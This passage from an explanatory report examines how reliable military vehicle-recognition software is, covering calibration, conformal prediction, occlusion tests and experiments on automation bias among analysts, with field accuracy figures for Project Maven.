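| 80% | 17% | 38% |

On these assumptions, a user willing to miss a fifth of the listed military vehicles would still see military labels on between a sixth and two fifths of the unlisted ones. The real curves will differ, but an AUC of 0.90 clearly allows more errors than readers might expect.

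The test also has only two civilian vehicles, both filmed at the same desert site as the rest, and Cuellar and colleagues do not score them separately. A vehicle labelled "unknown" may still be military. In the first test, the software was right to reject the T-72 tank because it was not on the software's list.

Radar tests follow the same plan. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) used a classifier for seven MSTAR types, with held-out types as the hard test. The classifier detected these much better when it had more training images per class. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) reports precise rejection of unknown types on MSTAR, and good recognition even when the depression angle or the version of the vehicle changed. But MSTAR contains no ordinary civilian trucks, so these studies mostly measure whether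 software can tell known military vehicles from unseen ones. Vehicle and background are also linked in MSTAR, so a network might reject a held-out vehicle because of the grass around it.

A different approach measures how unusual an image is. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained radar classifiers on simulated images with added noise (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025). Their software converted each new image into the network's internal features and measured its distance to the nearest training example. It flagged the image as an outlier if that distance was greater than that of 99% of the reference images.

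The method flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. It also flagged 16% to 32% of real MSTAR images of the ten vehicle types on the list, depending on the network, although the networks had classified 52% to 78% of those flagged images correctly. One network flagged 92% of the simulated images without added noise, and it had classified 92% of those flagged images correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of outlier test cannot replace a measure of whether the classifier is right. They did not test unlisted vehicle types, so the study does not show whether the method would flag the pickup.

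### Confidence and calibration

Software that accepts an image could still warn an analyst that its answer is doubtful. *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, a conference paper on radar recognition, argued that each answer should come with an estimate of its reliability and that the field had generally overlooked this need.

A confidence score must be calibrated to be useful, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. If a network gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it gives another 100 at 95% and 90 are right, it is overconfident by 5 points in that group. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

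Neural networks are often overconfident. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) found that a CNN judging whether an image contained a vehicle gave probabilities too close to zero and one. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a number before the softmax step. The scores 3, 1 and 0 in the earlier example gave softmax values of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Dividing them by 2 first gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. This lowers the network's confidence but doesn't change its answer, because the classes stay in the same order.

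Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared several calibration corrections on MSTAR, training at a depression angle of 15 degrees and testing at 17 or 30. Temperature scaling was the most consistent. Two other standard methods helped little or made calibration worse, and one of these was very sensitive to its settings. With a tenth of the training images, changing a single setting cut its ECE from 0.30 to 0.06. Users in the field would have no labelled images of the new conditions to help them choose that setting. Lee and Kim also used smaller training sets to imitate a larger change of conditions, which is a weak substitute for testing in a new place or season.

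Larger changes can undo calibration. *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) trained networks on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on matching classes from another, and calibration became severely worse. The images showed types of land use, not vehicles, but the cause was a change of image source, which military systems also face. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that keeping calibration under unforeseen changes remains a significant challenge.

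Calibration, like precision, depends on which vehicles are on the road. Suppose a system labels 1,000 vehicles as BTR-70s with 80% confidence, and 800 of the labels are right. On another road, it sees the same mix of vehicles plus 1,000 civilian trucks, which it also labels as BTR-70s with 80% confidence. Only 800 of the 2,000 labels, or 40%, are right there, although the software has not changed and the screen would still show 80% confidence.

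### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible classes instead of one. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the method guarantees that the set C(X) for a new image X contains the true class Y with at least the remaining probability:

P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

To guarantee 90% coverage, an engineer could set aside 99 labelled images that the network did not train on. For each image, the software computes 1 minus the softmax value of the true class, which is large when the network did badly. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 results, say 0.88. For every new image, the set includes each class with a softmax value of at least 0.12. An image with values of 0.55 for the T-72, 0.30 for the M60 and 0.10 for a carrier gives the set "T-72 or M60".

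If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the network is badly calibrated, though a poor network will produce large sets.

The argument holds only if the images are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which old and new images arrived carries no information. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) states the guarantee under this condition. A new season or region breaks this condition, and *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (2025) warns that the sets may then be inaccurate. The 99 images also cannot represent the next tank if they all come from one film of one tank, because they are then nearly identical.

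The guarantee also holds only on average over all vehicles. If 90% of the vehicles are tanks and 10% are trucks, a method whose sets always include the right answer for tanks and never for trucks still has 90% coverage. The pickup is not on any list, so no set can contain the right answer for it. A large set would show the analyst that the result is uncertain, but a softmax value of 0.9 for the BTR-70 produces a set with one member, which an analyst could easily take for certainty.

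Researchers have begun to apply the method to military recognition. In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) built prediction sets for radar using only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. Their work on confidence also included unknown classes. In *The Uncertain Object*, Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) applied the method to a detector for aerial and satellite surveillance, where it can limit the share of objects the detector misses. A strict limit on misses usually requires a lower detection threshold, which produces more false alarms for someone to check.

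### Partly hidden vehicles

Trees, walls, rain and snow often hide part of a vehicle. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested how this affects CLIP's ability to recognise 18 types of military vehicle in photographs. CLIP is a family of networks trained on captioned web images, so they can match a picture to a written class name without any training images of that class. The team covered between 0% and 100% of each image with grey, either in large areas or in scattered specks that imitated rain and snow.

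Scattered cover reduced accuracy far more than solid cover. With about 80% of the image covered, one of the better networks lost about 22 points of accuracy under one type of solid cover and 60 under imitation rain. This may be because the filters described earlier work on small windows of pixels. If specks cover 10% of the pixels at random, a window of 5 by 5 pixels has only a 7% chance of being untouched (0.9²⁵), whereas a solid block of the same total area leaves most windows clean. Transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, lost less accuracy than a CNN. A transformer and the CNN both had an accuracy of 34.8% on clear images, but on average across all levels of imitation snow, the transformer kept 60% of that accuracy and the CNN kept 38%.

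Van Woerden and colleagues also adapted one network to the 18 types, with 16 training images of each. They report robustness as average accuracy across all levels of cover, divided by accuracy on clear images. That measure fell after adaptation, partly because accuracy on clear images had risen so much. Multiplying the two figures gives the average accuracy itself:

| Training on the 18 types | Clear images | Average under imitation snow | Average under solid cover from one side |
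|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Final stage only | 84.0% | 30.2% | 62.1% |
| Whole network | 93.3% | 41.5% | 70.3% |

Training the whole network therefore helped under both kinds of cover. Training only the final stage gained nothing under snow, and with 30% of the image covered it did worse than no training at all, at 43.1% against 49.1%. (The abstract gives its accuracy on clear images as 88.0%, not 84.0%.)

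These tests were entirely digital. The percentages refer to the whole image, so 30% cover may hide much more or much less than 30% of the vehicle. Real snow also lies on the hull and changes the ground. The list of vehicles included only one truck, a military one. CLIP works from written names, so a user could add "civilian truck" without collecting images, but the study did not try this.

Most radar tests of partial cover also simulate the cover digitally. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) describes the usual method, which adds 10% to 50% cover to the MSTAR test images. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) tested nine conditions on MSTAR, including cover, which was one of the few its team had to simulate. A real tree returns its own radar echoes, which a blanked-out area does not reproduce.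 The STORE images used by Liezenga and colleagues contain vehicles behind real trees and rain, but the study reports scores by viewpoint and object size, not by how much of each vehicle was hidden.

### Camouflage, decoys and altered images

An opponent may also try to mislead the software. Researchers study "adversarial" changes, which they compute to make a network fail. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) summarizes earlier work as showing that such changes can reliably fool classifiers and detectors, though mostly on uniform images with a single class of object. Van Etten tried 24 of them on more varied drone images of buses, cars, trucks and vans. Their effect depended heavily on how opaque they were, and Van Etten questions whether they count as camouflage. A conspicuous mark may confuse one network but still draw the attention of a person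 or other software.

This was a digital test, in which software changed existing images. In the field, a change to a vehicle has to work in different light, at different distances and from different angles. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) criticises earlier studies for often neglecting whether such changes could be built. Large drops in performance in digital tests therefore show that networks have a weakness, but they are a poor estimate of how often an opponent could exploit it.

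Public test results for physical decoys are even scarcer. An option to reject unknown vehicles is unlikely to help much against a good decoy, because the decoy resembles a class the system knows. Even a well-calibrated confidence score is of little use against decoys if the test images contained none. Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones endangers real civilian trucks, because operators who know of the practice have a reason to distrust the label "truck".

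### A second sensor or a second opinion

A second sensor can reduce errors on known vehicles when the two sensors fail on different images. It does not solve the problem of the pickup if both networks can choose only from the same list of military vehicles. The networks may label the truck differently, which could serve as a warning. But if the software accepts a label only when both networks agree, and each network correctly names 90% of real military vehicles with independent errors, the software will reject 19% of those vehicles.

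Combining sensors also does not necessarily make a system better at detecting its own errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) combined infrared and visible images to find drones and measured how well each system's uncertainty separated its wrong classifications from its right ones. The AUC was 0.908 for infrared alone, 0.912 for visible images alone and at most 0.892 for the combinations, even though the combined uncertainty was well calibrated. Results might differ for ground vehicles.

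The remaining option is to refer doubtful images to a person. In the tests by Rainey and colleagues, the best network misclassified 172 of 1,345 real radar images. The outlier test flagged 432 images, including 96 of the misclassified ones. A person who checked all 432 without making a mistake would correct 56% of the errors, leaving 76 wrong labels among the unchecked images. At one minute per image, this would take about seven hours, with four or five checks for every error found. Checking the same number of images at random would correct about 55 errors.

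All of those images showed vehicles on the list, and every one reached the classifier. In a full system, the detector may miss a vehicle. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) points out that the system then never shows it to the operator. To find such misses, people would have to search some of the images in which the software found nothing, although the software is meant to save them that work.

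## Experiments with people who use recognition aids

Referring doubtful images to a person helps only if the person corrects more errors than they add. Psychologists study this by giving people images to judge, along with advice from a machine, and controlling how often the advice is right. People can follow wrong advice or overlook something because the machine did not mark it (automation bias), or ignore advice that would have helped (algorithm aversion). Both problems were familiar by the early 2000s, when Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues ran three visual detection experiments with nearly 275 students to compare reliance on automated and human aids.

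### Why two judges can do worse than one

Suppose an aid sorts vehicles into military and civilian and is right 90% of the time. An analyst working alone is right 75% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. Their answers on 1,000 images would divide like this:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 675 | 75 |
| Analyst wrong | 225 | 25 |

They disagree on 300 images. An analyst who follows the aid on a random half of these ends up with 825 right answers, which beats the analyst's own 750 but falls short of the aid's 900. To beat the aid, the analyst must be able to tell its good advice from its bad. Accepting 80% of the right advice and rejecting 80% of the wrong would give 675 + 180 + 60 = 915. In general, the pair does better than the aid alone only if

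75 × (share of wrong advice rejected) > 225 × (share of right advice rejected).

The analyst therefore has to reject wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice, or about sixteen times as often if the aid is right 98% of the time. Studies cited in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* found that people trust an accurate machine more than an inaccurate one. This helps them choose between aids, but not identify which of an aid's answers are wrong.

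It is also optimistic to assume that the person and the aid make independent errors, since a blurred image is hard for both. Using an aid can make a person's errors more like the aid's. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after they stopped using it. An analyst who trains with a flawed aid may therefore become less able to catch its mistakes.

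### Following wrong advice

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants took part in 12 simulated drone strikes. In each, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire. The robot described itself as fallible, but its opinions were random and contradicted the participant half the time.

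When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and the 423 online participants in the second did so in 67.3%. Accuracy in these disagreements fell from 72.1% for initial answers to 53.8% for final answers in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. People almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over all rounds fell by about half as much, to roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

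The 41.3% is puzzlingly low. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, about 45% would have ended up right, and Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to reverse right ones, which should have raised the share further. The overall pattern does not depend on that figure. It also does not depend much on the robot's humanlike manner, because people still changed 65.1% of the answers contradicted by a version that gave its opinion only in a text box.

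These participants could not check the advice because the symbol had disappeared, whereas an analyst can usually look at the image again. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. It is reasonable to follow an adviser you believe is better than you, and nothing in the game showed them that this belief was false.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task that let participants check the advice to some extent. The 9,000 adults, from nine countries, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds per image, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer, which they did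 23% of the time. In the practice rounds they had averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, barely better than guessing, so most had little reason to stick to their first answer. Switching could also be correct, since half the advice was right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are calculated over rounds with both right and wrong advice. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the study's statistical model estimates 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

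The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with the civilians' 52%. This may explain part of the difference, since people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. A difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Even so, the civilians seem to have resisted wrong advice far better than the people in the drone game, and the most likely reason is that they had a picture to check it against.

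### Ignoring right advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice from the AI in 44.4% of cases and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The counts do not support this. They say that the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but it includes too many rounds for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis has nearly as many, 516. It therefore appears to count cadets as rejecting the AI's advice even when they were right from the start and the AI agreed with them, because they did not switch answers.

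If half the advice was right, as the random design implies, then based on the same counts, the cadets used it to correct about 30 errors and made 20 new ones. The civilians corrected about 80 and made 143 new ones. Advice no better than chance thus lowered the civilians' accuracy by about four percentage points and did not measurably reduce the cadets' accuracy.

Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that participants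 were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The team found no automation bias.

This is the largest military sample in these experiments, and the result counts against the view that soldiers simply defer to machines. But the experiment compared advice from a computer with advice from an officer. People who approve too many strikes on an officer's advice, and slightly fewer on a computer's, show aversion to the computer by this measure but may still be checking its advice too little. The task was also to approve a strike, which involves more than recognising a vehicle. Someone who hesitates to let software influence a decision to kill might still accept its label for a truck without checking it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, one participant called the AI "useful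 for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice.

### False marks and missing marks

Software that searches an image can mark the wrong thing or miss a target. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), partly funded by the US Army, compared these two kinds of error. The participants, 83 students and 57 online volunteers, clicked on every tank they could find in simulated grassland while an aid placed tank icons over the scene. For one group the aid marked every tank but also some houses, and for the other it marked only tanks but missed some. Each person used six versions of the aid, from 25% to 100% reliable.

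For the group that saw false marks, "reliability" meant the aid's precision, since its recall was perfect. For the group with missing marks, it meant recall, since precision was perfect. At 25% reliability, the first group saw 9 marked tanks and 27 marked houses, and the second saw 36 tanks, 9 of them marked.

False marks did much more harm than missing ones. Even a fairly small number made people miss more tanks than they did with no aid, although the aid marked every tank. These people were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those whose aid left tanks unmarked, and twice as likely to click on something else. People whose aid left tanks unmarked never did worse than they did unaided, because they searched for longer and found the tanks themselves. People who saw many false marks spent less time on each scene, and Monfort and colleagues suggest that they gave up. False marks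 did the most harm with distant tanks, which are the hardest to check by eye.

Everyone did the unaided scenes first, so tiredness may have made the aids look a little worse than they were, but that would not explain the difference between the two groups. The false marks were on houses, which people can easily rule out at close range, while a truck that software has labelled as an armoured carrier is harder to dismiss.

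The finding that missing marks do no harm may apply only to poor aids. Participants had practised with an aid that was wrong three times out of four, so they knew they had to keep looking. Users of an aid that misses one tank in a hundred have little reason to search the rest of the image. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

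*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) cites similar findings from research on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. Conspicuous marks can draw specialists' attention away from unmarked abnormalities or lead them to stop searching too soon.

Marks can also carry more information than their designers intend. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers used an aid that was more likely to detect one kind of person than another. A mark meant only to show that someone was there was therefore also a clue to which kind of person it was.

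### When targets are rare

The medical studies found the worst effects when abnormalities were rare, and targets are normally rare in surveillance. The experiments on military tasks hardly test this condition, and none reproduces a watch of several hours in which nothing happens. An aircraft appeared in every round of the cadets' test, half the images in the drone game showed enemies, and only one scene in nine in the tank study contained neither a tank nor a false mark.

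People using recognition aids probably perform worse when targets are rare, for two reasons. Attention fades during a long watch, and Monfort and colleagues expect even highly motivated soldiers to lapse eventually. Rare targets also lower an aid's precision, which was only 16% in the earlier example with 1% military vehicles. The worst aid in the tank study had a precision of 25%, and even with far better aids, people missed more tanks than they did without any aid.

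### The case for aids

Several of these experiments are biased against the aid. The drone and aircraft tests gave random advice on a choice between two answers, which contains no information, so they could show harm or no effect but hardly any benefit. No armed force would knowingly field such an aid. If an aid is better than its user, even careless reliance on it improves the result. In the example at the start of this section, an analyst who followed the aid on a random 10% of disagreements would get 765 images right instead of 750, and always following it would give 900. By that reasoning, an army that discouraged reliance on a good aid would cause mistakes.

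Poor aids can help as well. Monfort and colleagues cite an earlier search experiment in which people performed better with a system that missed as many as 70% of the targets than with no aid, because each target it marked left one fewer for them to find. In their own study, people searched at least as fast with an aid as without one, and faster over part of the range. Speed matters when nobody would look at most of the images without an aid.

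People also make many mistakes when they identify targets without help. In the 2022 Army experiment on display design, 40 soldiers at a virtual guard post used camouflage to decide whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy. They misidentified 31% of friends and 15% of enemies, partly because the researchers had blended the two camouflage patterns to make some cases nearly impossible. The aid marked people without identifying them, so these errors were the soldiers' own. An accurate second opinion could have prevented some of them.

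This case depends on the aid being better in the conditions where people use it, which the laboratory tests give reason to doubt. If the accuracy of the aid in the example falls to 50% in unfamiliar terrain, an analyst who has learned to follow it every time gets 500 images right instead of 750.

Designers want to know the accuracy below which an aid should be switched off. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that reviews of past studies had put this threshold at 70%, but cautions that the figure averages over very different tasks. The 2018 tank study supports that caution, because the accuracy an aid needed varied with the type of error and the distance to the target.

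### Tests of remedies

Participants in the drone game gave their own answer before they saw the robot's, which should have made them look properly, but they still reversed most of the answers that differed from the robot's. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so judging first may still have helped somewhat. Holbrook and colleagues cite a test by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which forcing people to think analytically reduced overreliance. They suggest a compulsory pause before the advice appears, or showing it only on request.

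**Showing confidence.** The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when the adviser was described as still being tested. The matched civilians did not respond differently to the two descriptions. The cadets' response is sensible if such descriptions are true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. An undeserved reputation for thorough testing would therefore sway cadets more than civilians. A poorly calibrated confidence score on the screen would cause the same problem.

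US Army researchers hoped that a soft glow would distract soldiers less than the usual bright box. At the virtual guard post, neither display noticeably changed the error rate compared with no marks. With the box, soldiers let the approaching figure come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 metres instead of about 27.5. The figure always emerged near the same central path, so an aid could save little search time. The marks also did not show how certain the software was. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) addresses the display of uncertain threat information. *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019) uses simulation to study how precisely a mark must sit on its target.

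**Explaining the answer.** In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between the software and the human officers and made people readier to act on the software's recommendations. This is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Designs that prompt users to verify the answer worked best.

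Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the cadets' better results. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the study's model, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The study did not assign people to training at random, and the groups also differed in sex, skill at the task and the year of the test (2022 for the civilians, 2025 for the cadets). A little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers on an AI's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most.

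Practice on the recognition task itself seems more promising, because a person who can read the image can check the advice. Training also has to compensate for how poorly people judge whether an aid is helping them. Participants in the tank study trusted both kinds of aid about equally, although one harmed their performance far more. Monfort and colleagues therefore advise against giving soldiers complete freedom to adjust an aid's sensitivity. Soldiers have a strong reason to turn it up, because an enemy they miss can kill them, but the extra false marks may cause them to miss more enemies.

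The aircraft test doesn't isolate the effect of more time. Participants switched more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds hid more of the aircraft as well as increasing time pressure. The other experiments suggest that extra time is not enough by itself, and it is most likely to help when people have something to check and a reason to check it. In the drone game, participants had unlimited time to think but could no longer see the symbol. The tank search also had no time limit, yet people with many false marks still cut their searches short.

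### How well volunteers stand in for military crews

The cadets differed from the public at least in skill and in resistance to wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public was a reasonable substitute for military personnel, because low-ranking staff would do the aircraft task and there was no reason to expect a difference. Students are probably an adequate substitute in studies of basic perception, such as whether clutter makes a tank harder to see, but they are a poor one in studies of when to trust an aid, since that judgement depends on knowing the job and how often the aid has failed before.

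Even military samples differ from crews at work. Cadets have not yet served as officers, and the cadets studied took a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Age and experience also vary widely within the armed forces. *Leading the Convoy* compared reliance on a route-planning aid among 126 students, whose average age was 19, and 29 special-operations personnel, whose average age was 38.

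It is hard to predict which way danger would change the results. Fear of killing the wrong people could make crews more careful, and participants in the drone game were more likely to reverse an "enemy" answer than a "civilian" one. Fear of being killed could have the opposite effect, and the soldiers at the virtual guard post, whose task was to stop an attacker, leaned towards answering "enemy". Tiredness and time pressure leave less attention for checking, and Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stressful conditions may increase trust in machines.

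The recognition aids in these experiments are less realistic than the participants. Researchers mostly distributed the aids' errors at random, whereas the errors of real software cluster. Real software may label nearly every tank correctly for weeks and then mislabel every pickup at a certain distance. An analyst who had seen it identify the tanks correctly would then have reason to trust its wrong labels for the pickups.

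## Military trials and accuracy figures from the field

Most public figures on recognition outside the laboratory come from remarks by US officials, who seldom explain how accuracy was measured. The oldest figures for Project Maven date from December 2017, when its software was first used in a war zone. Analysts at an undisclosed site in the Middle East ran it on video from a ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. According to UAS Vision, a news site about drones, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days. Just over a week later, after several updates, the figure was about 80%.

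The rise shows better software only if the team scored both versions on the same video, since clearer footage in the second week could have had the same effect. A percentage for video also depends on what counts as one case. Suppose the software checks each frame separately and finds a certain car in a random 60% of them. Its recall is 60% if the testers count frames. If they count cars, it is practically 100%, because the chance of missing the car in all 30 frames of a single second is about one in a trillion. On the screen, the mark around the car would switch on or off about 14 times a second. (Real errors cluster in neighbouring frames, so the flicker would be slower.)

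Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a 2026 book on Project Maven, described analysts' experience with the early software in Somalia in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software's marks flickered and appeared on everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. After a specialist had worked alongside them and adjusted the display, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. This won over some sceptics, but one detection can't establish an accuracy rate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

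### The Air Force test of 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first worked on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the testers switched to a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

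The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not an earlier test score. That confidence was about 65 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change caused the poor result. Laboratory results on radar images make the angle a plausible cause. Simpson also gave neither the number of images nor the list of possible labels. A score of 25% would match random guessing among four equally common labels but would be well above chance with forty. The case is good evidence that a network can be wrong with high confidence after a change of viewpoint, but the 25% figure should not be applied to other software or to vehicles.

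### Soldiers and Maven in 2024

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, on the education site DeepLearning.AI, summarises a comparison of Maven and soldiers that Bloomberg published in 2024. In tests, analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. The training images came disproportionately from deserts, and the software did worse elsewhere. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) attributes the figures to Pentagon data and adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

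Neither account makes clear whether "correctly" refers to the share of vehicles found or the share of labels that were right, whether people and software judged the same images, or how much time the people had. The general pattern is still believable. A collection of papers from West Point's Modern War Institute (2026) also concludes that algorithms can search more material than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

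Taken at face value, the figures are the reverse of the earlier example, in which the aid was more accurate than the analyst. The table shows how 1,000 images would divide if soldiers and software sorted vehicles into two classes and made independent errors. It also assumes that soldiers remain 84% accurate in bad weather, which is probably too high.

| | Maven right 60% of the time | Maven right 30% of the time |
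|---|---|---|
| Both right | 504 | 252 |
| Only the soldier right | 336 | 588 |
| Only Maven right | 96 | 48 |
| Both wrong | 64 | 112 |

Such software would probably do harm as a second opinion. A soldier who consults Maven after judging an image can gain only on the 96 images that Maven alone got right, but can lose on the 336 that it alone got wrong. To benefit overall, the soldier has to accept Maven's answer more than 3.5 times as often when it alone is right as when it alone is wrong. If Maven's accuracy were 30%, that ratio would have to exceed 12.

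### Newer figures and audits

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image recognition in 2022. In a 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, acknowledged that "we all want a report card". He then gave a figure for latency, which had improved by 80% in a year. Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) defines latency as the time between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target. An 80% cut makes detection five times as fast, but it does not measure how often detections are correct. Whitworth told Defense One that analysts always look for corroboration before they treat an identification as positive.

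MeriTalk reported in 2025 that NGA had set criteria for the accuracy and reliability of recognition models, along with a standard "model card" for describing them. It had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. Outsiders would need the models' scores, and the conditions in which they were achieved, to know what accreditation means in practice.

Auditors have examined Maven several times, but most of their results are classified. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) completed a classified *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2019). MeriTalk reported that a 2022 review of Maven's contracts found that the team had not documented its approach to monitoring metrics. DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) announced an evaluation of how effectively NGA had integrated Maven and supplied it to the armed forces. The resulting *Joint Evaluation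 of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* appeared in February 2026. DoD OIG lists it as classified, with no redacted version, and its single recommendation is also secret.

The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for testing equipment under realistic conditions, has no chapter on Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes. According to Defense Daily, two members of Congress have asked the defence secretary to justify steep cuts to the office and the classification of weapons reports it used to publish.

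### Recognition and tracking in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US European Command set up a targeting cell with help from the 18th Airborne Corps. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson recounts that Maven's software was not suited to Ukraine, to snow or even to tanks. The team gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight on images of the column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find vehicles. The Americans passed locations to Ukrainian forces, sometimes only seconds before the Ukrainians sent a weapon.

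This shows that a well-funded team can adapt software quickly if it has fresh images. But pictures of one column show similar vehicles on the same roads in the same weather, so they vary little, like the frames of one SENSIAC film. Software trained on them might find the column again the next day but miss a lone tank under trees.

Drones that attack vehicles often need tracking software rather than recognition software. Manson estimates that Ukraine and Russia will each produce about four million drones this year, and jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Tracking software can stay locked on an object the operator has already chosen by finding the patch in each new frame that best matches it. The software doesn't have to identify the object, so it needs no list of vehicle types and will follow a bus as readily as a tank.

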